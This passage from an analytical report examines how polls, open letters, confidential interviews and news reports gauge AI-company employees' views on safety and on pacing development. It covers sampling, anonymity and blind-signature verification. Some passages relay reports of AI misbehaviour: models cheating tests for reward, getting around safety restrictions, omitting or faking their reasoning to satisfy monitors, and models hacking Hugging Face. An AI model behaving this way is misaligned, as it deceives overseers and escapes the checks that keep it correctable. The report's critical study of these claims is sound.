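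### Seventy-two per cent for a pause

Mousicos writes that respondents would support a "memorandum" to pause AI, presumably meaning a moratorium. If the questionnaire contained the same error, some respondents may have thought they were agreeing to sign a statement.

Support for a pause depends heavily on the other answers a poll offers. El Balad's *استطلاع* ("Poll"), an Arabic news report, gives the results of a Quinnipiac University poll that offered Americans four options. Thirty per cent wanted to pause the development of powerful AI until its safety could be assessed, 47 per cent wanted to slow it down, 14 per cent preferred the current pace and 5 per cent wanted to go faster. Fewer than half of the 77 per cent who wanted less speed chose a pause. If Movchan offered only a yes or a no, respondents who wanted a slowdown would probably have said yes. If they divided as the American public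 did, support for a pause would fall from 72 per cent to about 28.

In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults, 55 per cent said slowing AI down would be good and 13 per cent said it would be bad, while the rest were unsure or didn't answer (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Among the 103 researchers in the Cybernews survey, nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) appears to describe the same survey, and puts the share who wanted to slow or stop at more than half. A figure of 72 per cent among people who make their living from AI would be notable if it meant a full stop, but less so if it meant slowing down.

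### How impostors outnumber the people a pollster wants

Mousicos does not describe how Movchan found its respondents. Movchan may have asked contacts at the start-ups it represents, in which case most respondents probably do work in AI, but at an unusual set of companies. Or it may have bought answers from an online panel, a large pool of people who fill in questionnaires for small rewards. Panels work well for reaching common groups, such as parents or car owners, but poorly for rare ones, because a few people who falsely claim to belong can outnumber the real members.

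A hypothetical panel of 100,000 people includes 100 who work at frontier AI companies. The pollster asks everyone whether they do. All 100 say yes, and so do 1 per cent of the other 99,900, because they want the reward or clicked carelessly. That makes 999 false claims, so 1,099 people pass the screening question and only 9 per cent of them are genuine. For 90 per cent to be genuine, no more than about one in 9,000 of the other panel members could make a false claim.

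The result depends on how common the group is and on how well the pollster checks, as these illustrative cases show:

| Who the pollster wants | Genuine members who pass | Others who pass | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier company staff, 1% false claims | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| The same, after a second check that removes nine in ten false claims | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Frontier company staff, 5% false claims | 100 | 4,995 | 2% |
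| Anyone working in AI (5,000 in the panel), 1% false claims | 5,000 | 950 | 84% |

A bigger sample doesn't help, because the share of impostors stays the same. In the first case, we could learn almost nothing about frontier staff from an overall result of 82 per cent. We would get that result if all 100 frontier staff and 80 per cent of the impostors answered yes, or if no frontier staff and about 91 per cent of the impostors did.

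False claims are also getting easier to make in bulk. Sterling PR warns its clients that AI bots now pass as human respondents 99.8 per cent of the time. A publicity firm's blog is a weak source for so precise a number, but bots that claim whatever job the screening question requires would push a poll towards the third row of the table. AIWI's insider-knowledge questions have other drawbacks, but they are designed to address this problem.

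### Doteveryone's survey of 2019

Seven years earlier, the British think tank Doteveryone had surveyed people in the industry about similar matters and published much more about its methods. *People, Power and Technology* (Miller and Coldicutt, 2019) reports that the polling company Ipsos MORI surveyed 1,010 UK tech workers online between 25 February and 6 March 2019, selecting them using the government's definitions of digital, data and technology roles. The report includes the wording of the questions and the number of people who answered most of them, and Doteveryone published the full data tables. Doteveryone's project page, *Industry attitudes to responsible technology*, mistakenly dates the fieldwork to 12 to 15 March, the dates the report gives for a companion survey of the public. Readers can find the error by comparing the two documents.

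Ipsos MORI asked respondents whether they had ever felt that a decision at work about how to design, build or market a technology could harm people or society. Twenty-eight per cent (287 people) had, and it asked them what they had done about it. Fifty-one per cent had raised it with colleagues, 47 per cent with a manager or human resources, and 29 per cent with an outside body. Eighteen per cent had left the company, and only 10 per cent had done nothing.

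Among people working in AI, 59 per cent had seen such a decision, and 27 per cent of those had quit as a result, or about 16 per cent of everyone in AI. Of the AI workers who reported a concern, 93 per cent said it had been satisfactorily resolved, compared with 79 per cent of tech workers generally. AI workers also saw company policies as the most effective way to make their colleagues consider consequences, while the workforce as a whole preferred regulation.

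The report does not give the number of AI workers surveyed, which weakens its AI results. If there were 100, the 27 per cent who quit would be 16 people, and the 93 per cent whose concerns were resolved would be a share of at most 59. The concerns were also broad, including addictive features, job losses and products that went on sale without enough testing. The report is careful, but its wording is loose in places. Its summary describes the 59 per cent as having worked on products they felt might be harmful, although the question was about decisions they had seen.

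Doteveryone's 10 per cent and Movchan's 82 per cent could both be true, because someone who says nothing in a meeting but later tells a colleague is silent by Movchan's count and active by Doteveryone's. The populations also differ, and Doteveryone's survey dates from 2019, before ChatGPT. The more reliable lesson from the 2019 survey is about method. Ipsos MORI asked people whether they had seen a troubling decision before asking what they did about it, so Doteveryone could separate those who had kept quiet from those who had nothing to report. The survey also covered the whole tech workforce, so Doteveryone could show that AI workers were about twice as likely as average to have seen such a decision.

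### What the poll could still be good for

If Movchan polled a broad group, anyone from machine learning engineers to product managers at small AI firms, the screening problem is much milder, as the last row of the table shows. The poll's main finding is then quite believable, because most people who have spent several years in a competitive industry have probably let a doubt pass in a meeting to protect their standing. The poll can't show whether this is worse in AI than elsewhere, since it has no comparison group, and another survey can't easily fill the gap. Writer, which sells AI systems to businesses, found that three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour for fear of retaliation (HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*), but it surveyed employees in general and asked a different question.

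Respondents cited fear of blacklisting and fear of losing equity about equally often, but the two call for different remedies. A company can promise not to touch anyone's shares, and an outsider can check the contract, but no company can promise that its rivals will hire someone with a reputation for making trouble. A better survey could ask frontier staff about each fear separately and include futility and loyalty as possible reasons for staying quiet.

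Publishing the questionnaire would show whether the 82 per cent has much to do with safety, and whether respondents were offered any alternative to a pause. Giving the base for each percentage would show what the 42 and 40 per cent are percentages of. The recruitment source and screening questions would let readers estimate how many impostors to expect. For readers interested in frontier companies, the most useful addition would be the number of respondents who worked at one. If the 5,000 AI workers in the table's last row included all 100 of the panel's frontier staff, they would still make up under 2 per cent of the people who passed the screening question, or about one person in a sample of 50.

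## An open letter with anonymous signatures: Pacing the Frontier

Readers of Movchan's poll could not tell whether any respondent worked at a frontier company. The signatories of Pacing the Frontier, a statement published on 28 July 2026, are easier to check because most gave their names and employers. About a quarter signed anonymously.

### What the signatories asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) makes one request in three short paragraphs. The signatories say that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Because competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, they ask the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They don't ask anyone to slow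 down now.

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that Altman told reporters OpenAI researchers had helped shape the letter. The letter came out shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, and some people may have signed in July who would not have signed in May.

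### Who signed

On the evening of 28 July, a GitHub user copied the full list of signatories. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) listed 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The other 18 worked at Microsoft, Amazon and smaller developers such as Thinking Machines and Mistral.

The total kept rising, to 1,224 the next day (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) and 1,324 on 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The highest figure is 1,386, which Jasmine Wang used to guess the size of the frontier workforce.

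The list gives an employer for every anonymous signatory, so it is possible to work out both the anonymous share and the turnout at each company on the first day:

| Employer | Signatories | Anonymous | Headcount | Signatories as share of headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 (24%) | 5,300 | 10% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 (18%) | 4,500 to 10,473 | 3% to 7% |
| Google | 191 | 67 (35%) | 10,219 (DeepMind) | 1.9% |
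| Meta | 62 | 11 (18%) | No usable figure | Unknown |
| Others | 18 | 3 (17%) | No usable figure | Unknown |

The headcounts are the weak part of these estimates. Anthropic's is from September, when the company was probably larger than in July, so 10 per cent may be slightly too low. OpenAI's lower headcount comes from press reports. Its higher one and DeepMind's are LinkedIn counts that Andrew Trask used in a calculation reproduced by thezvi. LinkedIn includes anyone who lists the company as an employer. Trask's LinkedIn count for Anthropic in July was 5,567, more than the company's own total two months later, so LinkedIn probably overstates OpenAI's headcount too, and the true share there is probably closer to 7 per cent than to 3.

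The 1.9 per cent for Google divides signatories from across the company, including a security officer in Google Cloud, by the headcount of DeepMind alone, so DeepMind's real share must be lower. Google's signatories make up about 0.1 per cent of Alphabet's nearly 200,000 employees. Meta's figure has the same problem, since its signatories include a content producer and a Reality Labs engineer as well as AI researchers.

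### What a count of signatures measures

An open letter records only the people who agree with it, whereas a survey also records those who disagree. Nobody collects the reasons other people had for not signing, so the number of signatures gives only a minimum number of supporters. At Anthropic, support for the request could be anywhere from 10 to 100 per cent of staff.

People who did not sign may have disagreed with the letter, never seen it, agreed but disliked petitions, or thought the text too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an outsider who wants much stronger measures, complained that the statement understated the danger, and some employees probably thought the same. Others signed late. At least 190 more people appeared on the list between 28 July and 2 August. All of them would have looked like non-supporters on the first evening, although a few may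 have already signed and been waiting for their signatures to be checked.

xAI, which by then belonged to SpaceX, shows how little an absence can mean. thezvi noticed that it was the one conspicuous gap in the list. Six weeks later, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow frontier development until safety research could catch up, and SpaceX's Elon Musk backed the call the same day, as did Altman (Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*). Whatever kept xAI's staff off the list, it was not that their chief executive would never support pacing.

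Even the minimum assumes that every signatory is a real employee, signed only once and meant it. A few Anthropic staff may have signed to please their managers because their chief executive's name was near the top.

The organisers also didn't approach people at random. thezvi thought that they had concentrated on senior staff, and that far more than 4 per cent of the best-known researchers had signed. That makes the list more impressive as a display of support but less useful as a sample. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, described "such strong consensus" across rival companies in an interview with Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The list shows that people at rival companies agree, but whether there is a consensus also depends on the views of those who didn't sign. The 533 signatures can't be used to estimate support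 among all Anthropic employees. A yes-or-no survey of only 200 of them, chosen at random, would measure it to within about 7 percentage points either way if they all answered, but outsiders have no staff list to draw the sample from.

### Signing was not dissent

The signatories include Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and several of the company's co-founders; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta AI; and Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), so engineers there who signed were agreeing with management.

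The statement also placed little burden on the companies, because it calls on a government to prepare something and does not bind any company to act. The drafting made it easier for people with quite different views to sign. thezvi praised the organisers for separating preparation from action, for choosing the word "pacing" over "pause", and for leaving out the full extent of the danger, so that people could sign without accepting a particular view of the risk.

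The comments ranged widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world had to coordinate to slow down to survive. Gao's colleague Micah Carroll thought an indefinite ban on AI development might become urgent. Another OpenAI signatory, who posts as viemccoy, was "not in favor of stopping". Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary but wanted a plan for one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause, which may be true of most of them but isn't true of all.

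One named signatory went much further than the letter's text. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*). On the July list, Coxon's signature looks the same as Amodei's. A count of signatures doesn't distinguish someone ready to leave over the issue from someone who thought the request was reasonable and quickly signed it.

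For the same reason, the list is weak evidence about the 72 per cent of AI workers who supported a pause in Movchan's poll. The signatories answered a different and much milder question.

### Does a 24 per cent anonymous share measure fear?

The 267 anonymous signatures can't simply be read as a count of frightened employees. If fear of the employer were the main reason for anonymity, it should be rarest where the employer approved of the statement. Anthropic endorsed it and its chief executive signed it, yet 24 per cent of its signatories withheld their names, compared with 18 per cent at OpenAI, which also endorsed it, and 18 per cent at Meta, which did not. Google did not endorse it either, and its 35 per cent fits the fear explanation better. Meta's lower figure would then need another explanation, although it is based on only 11 people.

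Timing may explain part of this. Many people must have signed before the launch, possibly without knowing that their company would support the letter. People also have many reasons to stay anonymous that have nothing to do with their employer. An engineer may not want calls from journalists, or may plan to work in government later. viemccoy expected followers who favour faster AI development to object. A foreign national may hesitate to sign a petition about US policy by name, although at least one Anthropic signatory who mentioned being a foreign national did so.

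The larger difficulty is that the most frightened people don't sign at all. Suppose two companies each have 200 employees who agree with a letter, of whom 100 sign by name and 100 are afraid to be identified. At the first company, staff trust the organisers, so all 100 frightened employees sign anonymously and the anonymous share of signatures is 50 per cent. At the second, staff don't trust the organisers to keep a secret, so only 10 of the 100 sign and the anonymous share is 9 per cent (10 out of 110), though the level of fear is the same. A low share can therefore mean either that staff feel safe or that they feel too unsafe to give anyone their names.

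The split between named and anonymous signatories also depends partly on other people's decisions. The well-known OpenAI employee who posts as roon is listed under that pseudonym. According to a post that thezvi quoted, roon signed with a real name, but the organisers decided that the pseudonym was cooler. akrolsmir counted several single-word entries, such as "Jun" and "Moye", as named.

Anthropic's staff provide better evidence of why people stay silent. About nine in ten did not sign a statement that their company endorsed. Few of them can have feared punishment for agreeing with their chief executive, so most probably had more ordinary reasons for not signing.

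Employees may since have become warier of signing by name. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October, Balesni, Korbak and Wang, all appear on the July list under their own names. So do 269 other OpenAI staff, including the chief scientist, and nothing suggests that the dismissals were connected to signing. But an employee deciding whether to sign the next letter may still suspect a connection.

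### Two letters that did challenge employers

The Right to Warn letter of June 2024 had 13 signatories, about a hundredth as many as Pacing the Frontier, and six of them were anonymous. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, and the only current employee of any company who signed openly was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The signatories opposed their employers' own practices, and asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to block criticism about risks, to let staff take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body through a "verifiably anonymous process", and not to retaliate against people who went public when other routes had failed.

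The 2024 letter had only thirteen signatories, and the organisers plainly chose whom to approach, so 46 per cent is no better than 24 per cent as a measure of fear in the industry. Still, all four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, which is hard to attribute to shyness, particularly as the company had been threatening people's equity until a few weeks earlier. Nanda, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who signed the 2024 letter, also signed the 2026 letter by name, and Saunders and Ziegler now work at Anthropic.

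In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". Anthropic was then refusing the Pentagon's demand to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that kill without human oversight. The signatories wanted their own companies to hold the same limits, so they were opposing something their employers might soon do. By the evening of 26 February, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed, some of them anonymously, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The signatories made up under 0.1 per cent of Alphabet's staff and perhaps 1 per cent of OpenAI's.

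Google's number is close to the 191 who signed in July. OpenAI's rose about eightfold, from just over 40 to 330. OpenAI had endorsed the July statement and Google had not, so the difference fits the idea that an employer's approval makes people much more willing to sign. The comparison is rough because the signatures were counted at different stages of the two campaigns, which covered very different subjects. A Google engineer might care a lot about weapons but little about automated research.

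### How organisers can check that a signatory is real

It is unclear how the organisers of Pacing the Frontier checked the anonymous signatories, or who now holds their names. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) described the 1,273 signatories on 30 July as "verified", which suggests some check. Roon's account implies that the organisers knew the real name behind at least one pseudonym. If they also know who the 267 unnamed signatories are, those signatures are confidential rather than anonymous.

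The simplest membership check uses work email. The organiser sends a code to the person's company address, and the person enters it on the sign-up page. This is easy to run and hard for an outsider to fake. However, it usually tells the organiser the person's name, since most work addresses contain it, and it leaves the employer a record of who received the code and when. That record could expose people who sign up if the company's security team can search staff email for leakers, as AIWI's collection of cases suggests OpenAI's can. The check also excludes former staff, who no longer have a company address.

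A **trusted intermediary**, such as a lawyer, can verify signatories without involving their employer. The person shows a badge or pay slip on a video call from home, and the intermediary tells the organiser only that, for example, a Google employee wishes to sign. The organiser never learns the name, but the intermediary knows both who the person is and what they signed. In a survey, the intermediary can instead give each verified employee a random code to enter in the questionnaire, and never see the answers. But if the intermediary records who received each code, combining that list with the survey responses would identify everyone.

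An employee-only app can verify once that someone works at a company and rely on that check many times. Blind, the app behind the poll of Indian workers, asks new users to confirm a work address and then lets them post under pseudonyms in a channel for their company. An organiser who ran a poll there would see only totals. The employer's mail log might show who had joined Blind, but people join to compare salaries, so membership is poor evidence that somebody signed a letter or answered a poll. Users also have to trust the app. In December 2018 TechCrunch reported that Blind had left a database online without a password, exposing some users' work email addresses. A poll on the app also reaches only the kind of employee who uses it.

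### Blind-signature tokens

With a blind-signature token (unrelated to the app Blind), nobody needs to know both who a person is and what they signed. David Chaum proposed blind signatures in 1982 for untraceable electronic payments, and compared them to signing an envelope lined with carbon paper. A voter seals a slip inside the envelope, and an official checks the voter's identity and signs the outside, which copies the signature onto the slip. The voter later removes the slip and hands it in. The official can see that the signature is genuine but has never seen that slip before.

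A *signature* here means a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check. In a toy example, we replace every result with its remainder after division by 33. The verifier publishes the number 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. They match because raising any number from 0 to 32 to the power 3 and then to the power 7 gives back the original.

1. An employee picks a random serial number, 5, and a random blinding number, 2, and tells nobody either of them. They calculate 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and send the 7 to the verifier with proof of employment.
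2. The verifier checks the proof, notes that this person has had their one token, and signs by raising 7 to the secret power 7. The remainder is 28, which goes back to the employee.
3. The employee divides 28 by the blinding number and gets 14. The token is the pair (5, 14).
4. Days later the employee submits the token with their signature to the letter. The organiser raises 14 to the public power 3, gets 2,744, and finds the remainder is 5. That matches the serial number, so the token must have come from the verifier.

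In general, for a serial number *m*, a blinding number *r*, a public power *e* and a secret power *d*, the verifier signs *m* × *rᵉ* and returns *mᵈ* × *r*. Dividing by *r* leaves *mᵈ*, an ordinary signature on *m*.

If the organiser now shows the verifier the serial number 5 and asks who it belongs to, the verifier remembers only that somebody sent a 7. But an employee with the serial number 4 and the blinding number 10 would also have sent a 7, since 4 × 10³ = 4,000 and the remainder is 7. Every request fits every token equally well, so no amount of computing power can match a request to its token. Somebody who cracked the secret key could forge tokens but still could not identify a signatory. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and scramble the serial number before signing it, because the toy version is easy to forge.

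The organiser rejects any serial number that has already appeared, which stops people from signing twice. If the verifier uses a separate key for each company, the token also shows the signatory's employer.

The system still depends on some trust. A dishonest verifier could invent supporters by issuing tokens to people who don't exist, so it should publish how many it has issued. It could also mark a suspect's token by giving that person a key that nobody else has. Publishing the keys in advance, and having employees check that theirs is on the list, prevents this. None of these measures can stop an employee from giving a token to a friend.

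### What logs and timing still reveal

The four checks leave different people holding different facts:

| Check | What the organiser learns | What a third party learns | What the employer's own logs may show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent to work email | Name and signature | Nothing, as there is none | Who received a code, and when |
| Trusted intermediary | Employer only | Name and signature | Nothing, if the person uses their own device |
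| Poll on Blind | Totals for each company | Work address at sign-up, and possibly votes | Who joined the app |
| Blind-signature token | Employer only | Who collected a token | Who collected one, if the check uses work email |

A token's cryptography does not hide when somebody used it. Someone holding both the verifier's and the organiser's logs could match entries made minutes apart, as with date-stamped survey answers. If only two Google employees have collected tokens when the first Google signature arrives, it belongs to one of them. Anonymity depends on how many people have collected tokens, so a careful organiser would issue them for a fortnight before accepting any, and ask people to wait a day or two and then submit from a private connection. The sign-up site should keep no record of internet addresses, since the same home internet address in both logs would link a person to their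 signature.

The verifier's list is sensitive even though it doesn't show who signed, because an employer who obtained it would know which staff had wanted the option to sign. The employer would learn less from it if the verifier issued tokens for many purposes or offered one to every employee, just as an employer learns little from knowing that someone has joined Blind.

Publishing the list can also reveal roughly when people signed. Outsiders copied the Pacing the Frontier page when it had 1,134 signatures, and it later had 1,171. Anyone with two copies can see which employers gained anonymous signatories in between. This hardly matters at Google, but the first copy listed only one anonymous signatory each from Mistral, Imbue and humans&. A colleague at a small company who knew roughly when the entry appeared might need only a few guesses to identify the signatory. The organisers could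 avoid this by adding anonymous signatures in weekly batches and listing lone signatories under "other companies".

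## Confidential interviews and recorded testimony

People who give confidential interviews usually have to trust the interviewer with their names, whereas someone who signs a letter with a blind-signature token doesn't have to give the organiser theirs. Confidentiality lasts only as long as the interviewer keeps the promise and no court or employer obtains the notes. But interviews let researchers ask follow-up questions, such as whether a person saw an event or heard about it secondhand, what happened next, and why they told nobody at the time.

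### Gladstone AI's report for the State Department

In late 2022 the US State Department commissioned Gladstone AI, a four-person firm that briefs officials on AI, to assess the technology's national security risks. The firm worked on the report for thirteen months and, according to DailyAI, received $250,000 in federal money. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) argued in *Defense in Depth* that competition was pushing the frontier companies to neglect safety and security, and proposed a new regulatory agency with licensing powers. The title page attributes the views to the authors, not the government.

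The authors consulted more than 200 people, but only some worked at AI companies. The rest included officials from three governments, staff of cloud providers and AI safety organisations, and experts in security and computing. Egan reports for CNN, in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, that the people consulted at AI companies included top executives, whose reasons for talking differ from an engineer's. The executive summary does not break the total down, so the number of ordinary company staff might be 20 or 100.

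TIME reported that those staff came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, and described several of their concerns. One person worried about what the authors called their company's "lax approach to safety". Another feared that their company could not contain a system as capable as a human, which it expected to build soon. A person with "direct knowledge" of one company judged that it was gaming its safety evaluations by tuning models to pass tests whose questions it already knew. The authors also wrote that many companies could not withstand a sustained attack by a sophisticated thief, "by the private judgment of many of their own technical staff".

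Readers could not check these claims against a name or an employer. Gladstone refused to tie problems to particular companies, to protect its sources, The Washington Times (2024) reported, so readers can't tell whether the weak containment and the gamed evaluations occurred at one company or two. The companies could not respond usefully either, because any accusation might concern a rival. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously. The word "lax" is the report's summary, so it is poor evidence of how strongly the insider felt.

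Some of the stories also passed through several people. Edouard Harris, Gladstone's technology chief, told the newspaper that an insider had described a conversation to him in which a security official told an AI worker that China could not have stolen their company's work, because no Chinese model resembled it. The official might have been joking or giving a short answer to a longer question, and nobody who heard the story later could know.

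The firm did not explain in the executive summary or in interviews how it chose which remarks to publish. In GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris, the chief executive, said that the firm already knew the field's main contributors and spoke to executives, sceptics, and staff from policy, safety and capabilities teams. But Harris also told TIME that the firm had become a "de-facto clearing house" for the concerns of researchers who doubted their companies' course. Researchers without such concerns had little reason to contact it.

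According to a June 2024 statement from Gladstone AI, its founders were somewhat sceptical about regulating the industry until company insiders changed their minds. They were hardly neutral about the danger, though, having briefed cabinet secretaries on advanced AI before they won the contract. In *On the Gladstone Report*, the blogger Zvi (2024) already agreed with most of the findings but thought the report did not present them in a way that should convince an informed sceptic.

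In December 2023, Gladstone also asked frontier researchers ("a handful", according to Edouard Harris) how likely it was that 2024 would put the world on a path to catastrophe. If a handful means five, each answer counts for 20 per cent of the result.

Gladstone's most useful finding may be a reason for silence that Movchan's poll does not seem to have offered. Jeremie Harris said that many of the people who came forward expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they blew the whistle publicly. These staff kept quiet in public because they thought their views would matter inside the company, which is close to the opposite of thinking it futile to speak up.

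### Twelve people on camera

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI's hacking abilities and whether people can control advanced models, asked insiders to speak under their own names. After Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, it initially published twelve of the 22 video interviews it had recorded on the website frominside.ai. The twelve people in them work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

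Palisade explains in its FAQ why the group is unrepresentative, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania. The organisers approached people they already knew, most of those who agreed had something to say, and safety team members are over-represented. Palisade also says it broadly agrees with Coxon.

Over-representation of safety staff can by itself distort a survey's results substantially. Suppose 5 per cent of a company's researchers work on safety, and half of them want a halt to AI development, compared with 10 per cent of the other researchers. Then 12 per cent of all researchers want a halt. If safety staff make up half of an otherwise fair sample, the result would be 30 per cent.

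The videos show how people with similar fears reach different decisions. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more, which Nanda considered absurdly high, and would leave if the work did not directly reduce the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic, believing that AI needs real government oversight. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds of extinction to a coin toss. A questionnaire would have grouped all three together if it asked only whether staff were worried, and placed Nanda and Irving far apart if it asked only for a probability.

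Ladish is also the executive director of Palisade Research. Nanda is a former Anthropic employee too, according to the Right to Warn letter, but none of the company's 5,300 current staff appear in the published series.

Viewers may suspect that staff exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told them to be wary because the company pays her salary, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*. But marketing is a poor explanation for some of the testimony. Irving told Reuters that the companies overstate how much a slowdown depends on coordination and could stop on their own, a criticism that does not help their publicity.

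Because the speakers give their names, anyone can look up their careers, and a false statement would damage their reputations. But they are also easy targets for an employer or its lawyers, so on camera they tend to describe their beliefs and motives more freely than what happened in a particular meeting. Staff who fear retaliation will mostly decline, so the same few people appear repeatedly. Nanda had signed both the Right to Warn letter and Pacing the Frontier, and another interviewee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had helped organise the first. Adding up the names from letters, videos and press interviews would count some people three times.

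People who have just resigned can often say more. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's published safety reports and resigned around the time the company dismissed Balesni, Korbak and Wang. Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes his complaint that the companies are not being nearly careful enough and that the problem lies in their culture as well as their rules. Robinson worries little about human extinction, so readers who find such fears far-fetched can't dismiss his criticism on that ground. However, people who resign in protest are dissatisfied by definition, and contented colleagues rarely publish their reasons for staying.

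### A dozen employees and six different claims

Reporters can protect sources who would never appear on video. For its May 2025 article *AI research takes a backseat to profits*, CNBC spoke to more than a dozen AI professionals, some of whom asked not to be named because they had no permission to speak publicly. Many companies require that permission for any press interview, so a request for confidentiality does not always mean the source is afraid.

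In September 2026, *The New York Times* described how staff reacted to Coxon's resignation, drawing on a dozen employees of several companies. The Irish Times carried the article, which gives a separate number of sources for most claims:

| What the article reports | Sources given |
|---|---|
| Staff met in chats, office channels and private dinners to organise | A dozen employees |
| Staff at three companies gathered after the Hugging Face hack to discuss what to do | Nine |
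| Some staff were urging top executives to pause development | Six |
| Altman told a staff meeting that OpenAI would slow down alongside rivals | Two people who attended |
| Companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed a pause among themselves | Two people with knowledge of the matter |
| Some staff joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed | Two |

The claims with more sources are not the better-established ones. Only two people reported the Altman remark, but both were in the room, and what someone said at a meeting is a matter of fact that a witness can report. Altman publicly endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown within days, which is consistent with their account. The nine people who described the gatherings can establish that people met, but not that "many agreed that AI was being built too rapidly", because people who disagreed were less likely to attend.

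### How two dozen sources became a nearly universal alarm

Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills attributed this to "more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates". Some of the people Mills cited were outside the two companies, and a source familiar with a debate could be a former employee, an investor or an outside researcher.

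An earlier Axios article shows why an unnamed source's vantage point matters. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) cites a source close to the Trump administration who said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, and a White House official who called the company an incredible partner. Because the article describes both sources, readers can at least ask what each person wanted from the company, instead of seeing only two anonymous voices contradicting each other.

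Mills's sources were most informative about how control becomes difficult. Companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safety restrictions. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model wrote before answering. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes leave the reasoning out or write a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them. An outside researcher with access to the models could test this claim, and its truth does not depend on how many employees believe it.

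Other people soon repeated the count in a stronger form. In Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026), published two days later, Sophia Sheera described the sources as employees, writing that "more than two dozen OpenAI and Anthropic employees" were developing models too powerful to release safely. The headline said models would "soon" be able to trick people, while the researcher Mills quoted had said this would happen if companies kept making models much smarter. Senator Brian Schatz went further and described the alarm as nearly universal, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Representative Greg Casar concluded that the public should hear from these employees directly, a conclusion the article could support.

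Anthropic and OpenAI together employ at least 9,800 people. If all of the two dozen sources worked there, they would make up about one in 400 of the staff. If OpenAI reaches its hiring target, the combined staff would be 13,300 and the sources would make up about one in 550.

The number of sources is almost no guide to how many employees agree with them, because it depends more on the reporter's time and contacts than on opinion inside the companies. If only 1 per cent of the 9,800 employees thought the models too dangerous to release, that would be 98 people, and a reporter with good contacts could find 24 of them. If 90 per cent thought so, the reporter might also stop at 24, having enough for a story. The July statement on pacing gives a far higher minimum, with 863 signatories from the two companies, but for a much milder proposition.

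Mills may have had better grounds for writing "many employees" than the number of sources suggests, since each source could also describe colleagues' views. Twenty-four people who each knew the opinions of 30 colleagues would cover 720 people if none of those colleagues overlapped. In practice their circles overlap and friends tend to agree with each other, and someone worried enough to call a reporter probably has worried friends.

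The companies' replies partly confirm the account. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security, and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither company addressed how many of its staff wanted to keep the models unreleased.

Interviewers sometimes warn their audience that a memorable interviewee may not be typical. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has attended parties and conferences and held off-the-record interviews to learn how AI researchers think, described one man who worried that humans, whom he called monkeys, would still be in charge after superintelligent AI arrived. In the extract published by Qureshi, Sun added that this was probably not a common view inside the companies. That is only an impression too, but it stops listeners from assuming that the man is representative.

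### What one accurate account can establish

Workforce size matters for estimating how many people hold a view, but not for establishing whether something happened. A simple calculation shows why, using the Altman meeting as an example with invented numbers.

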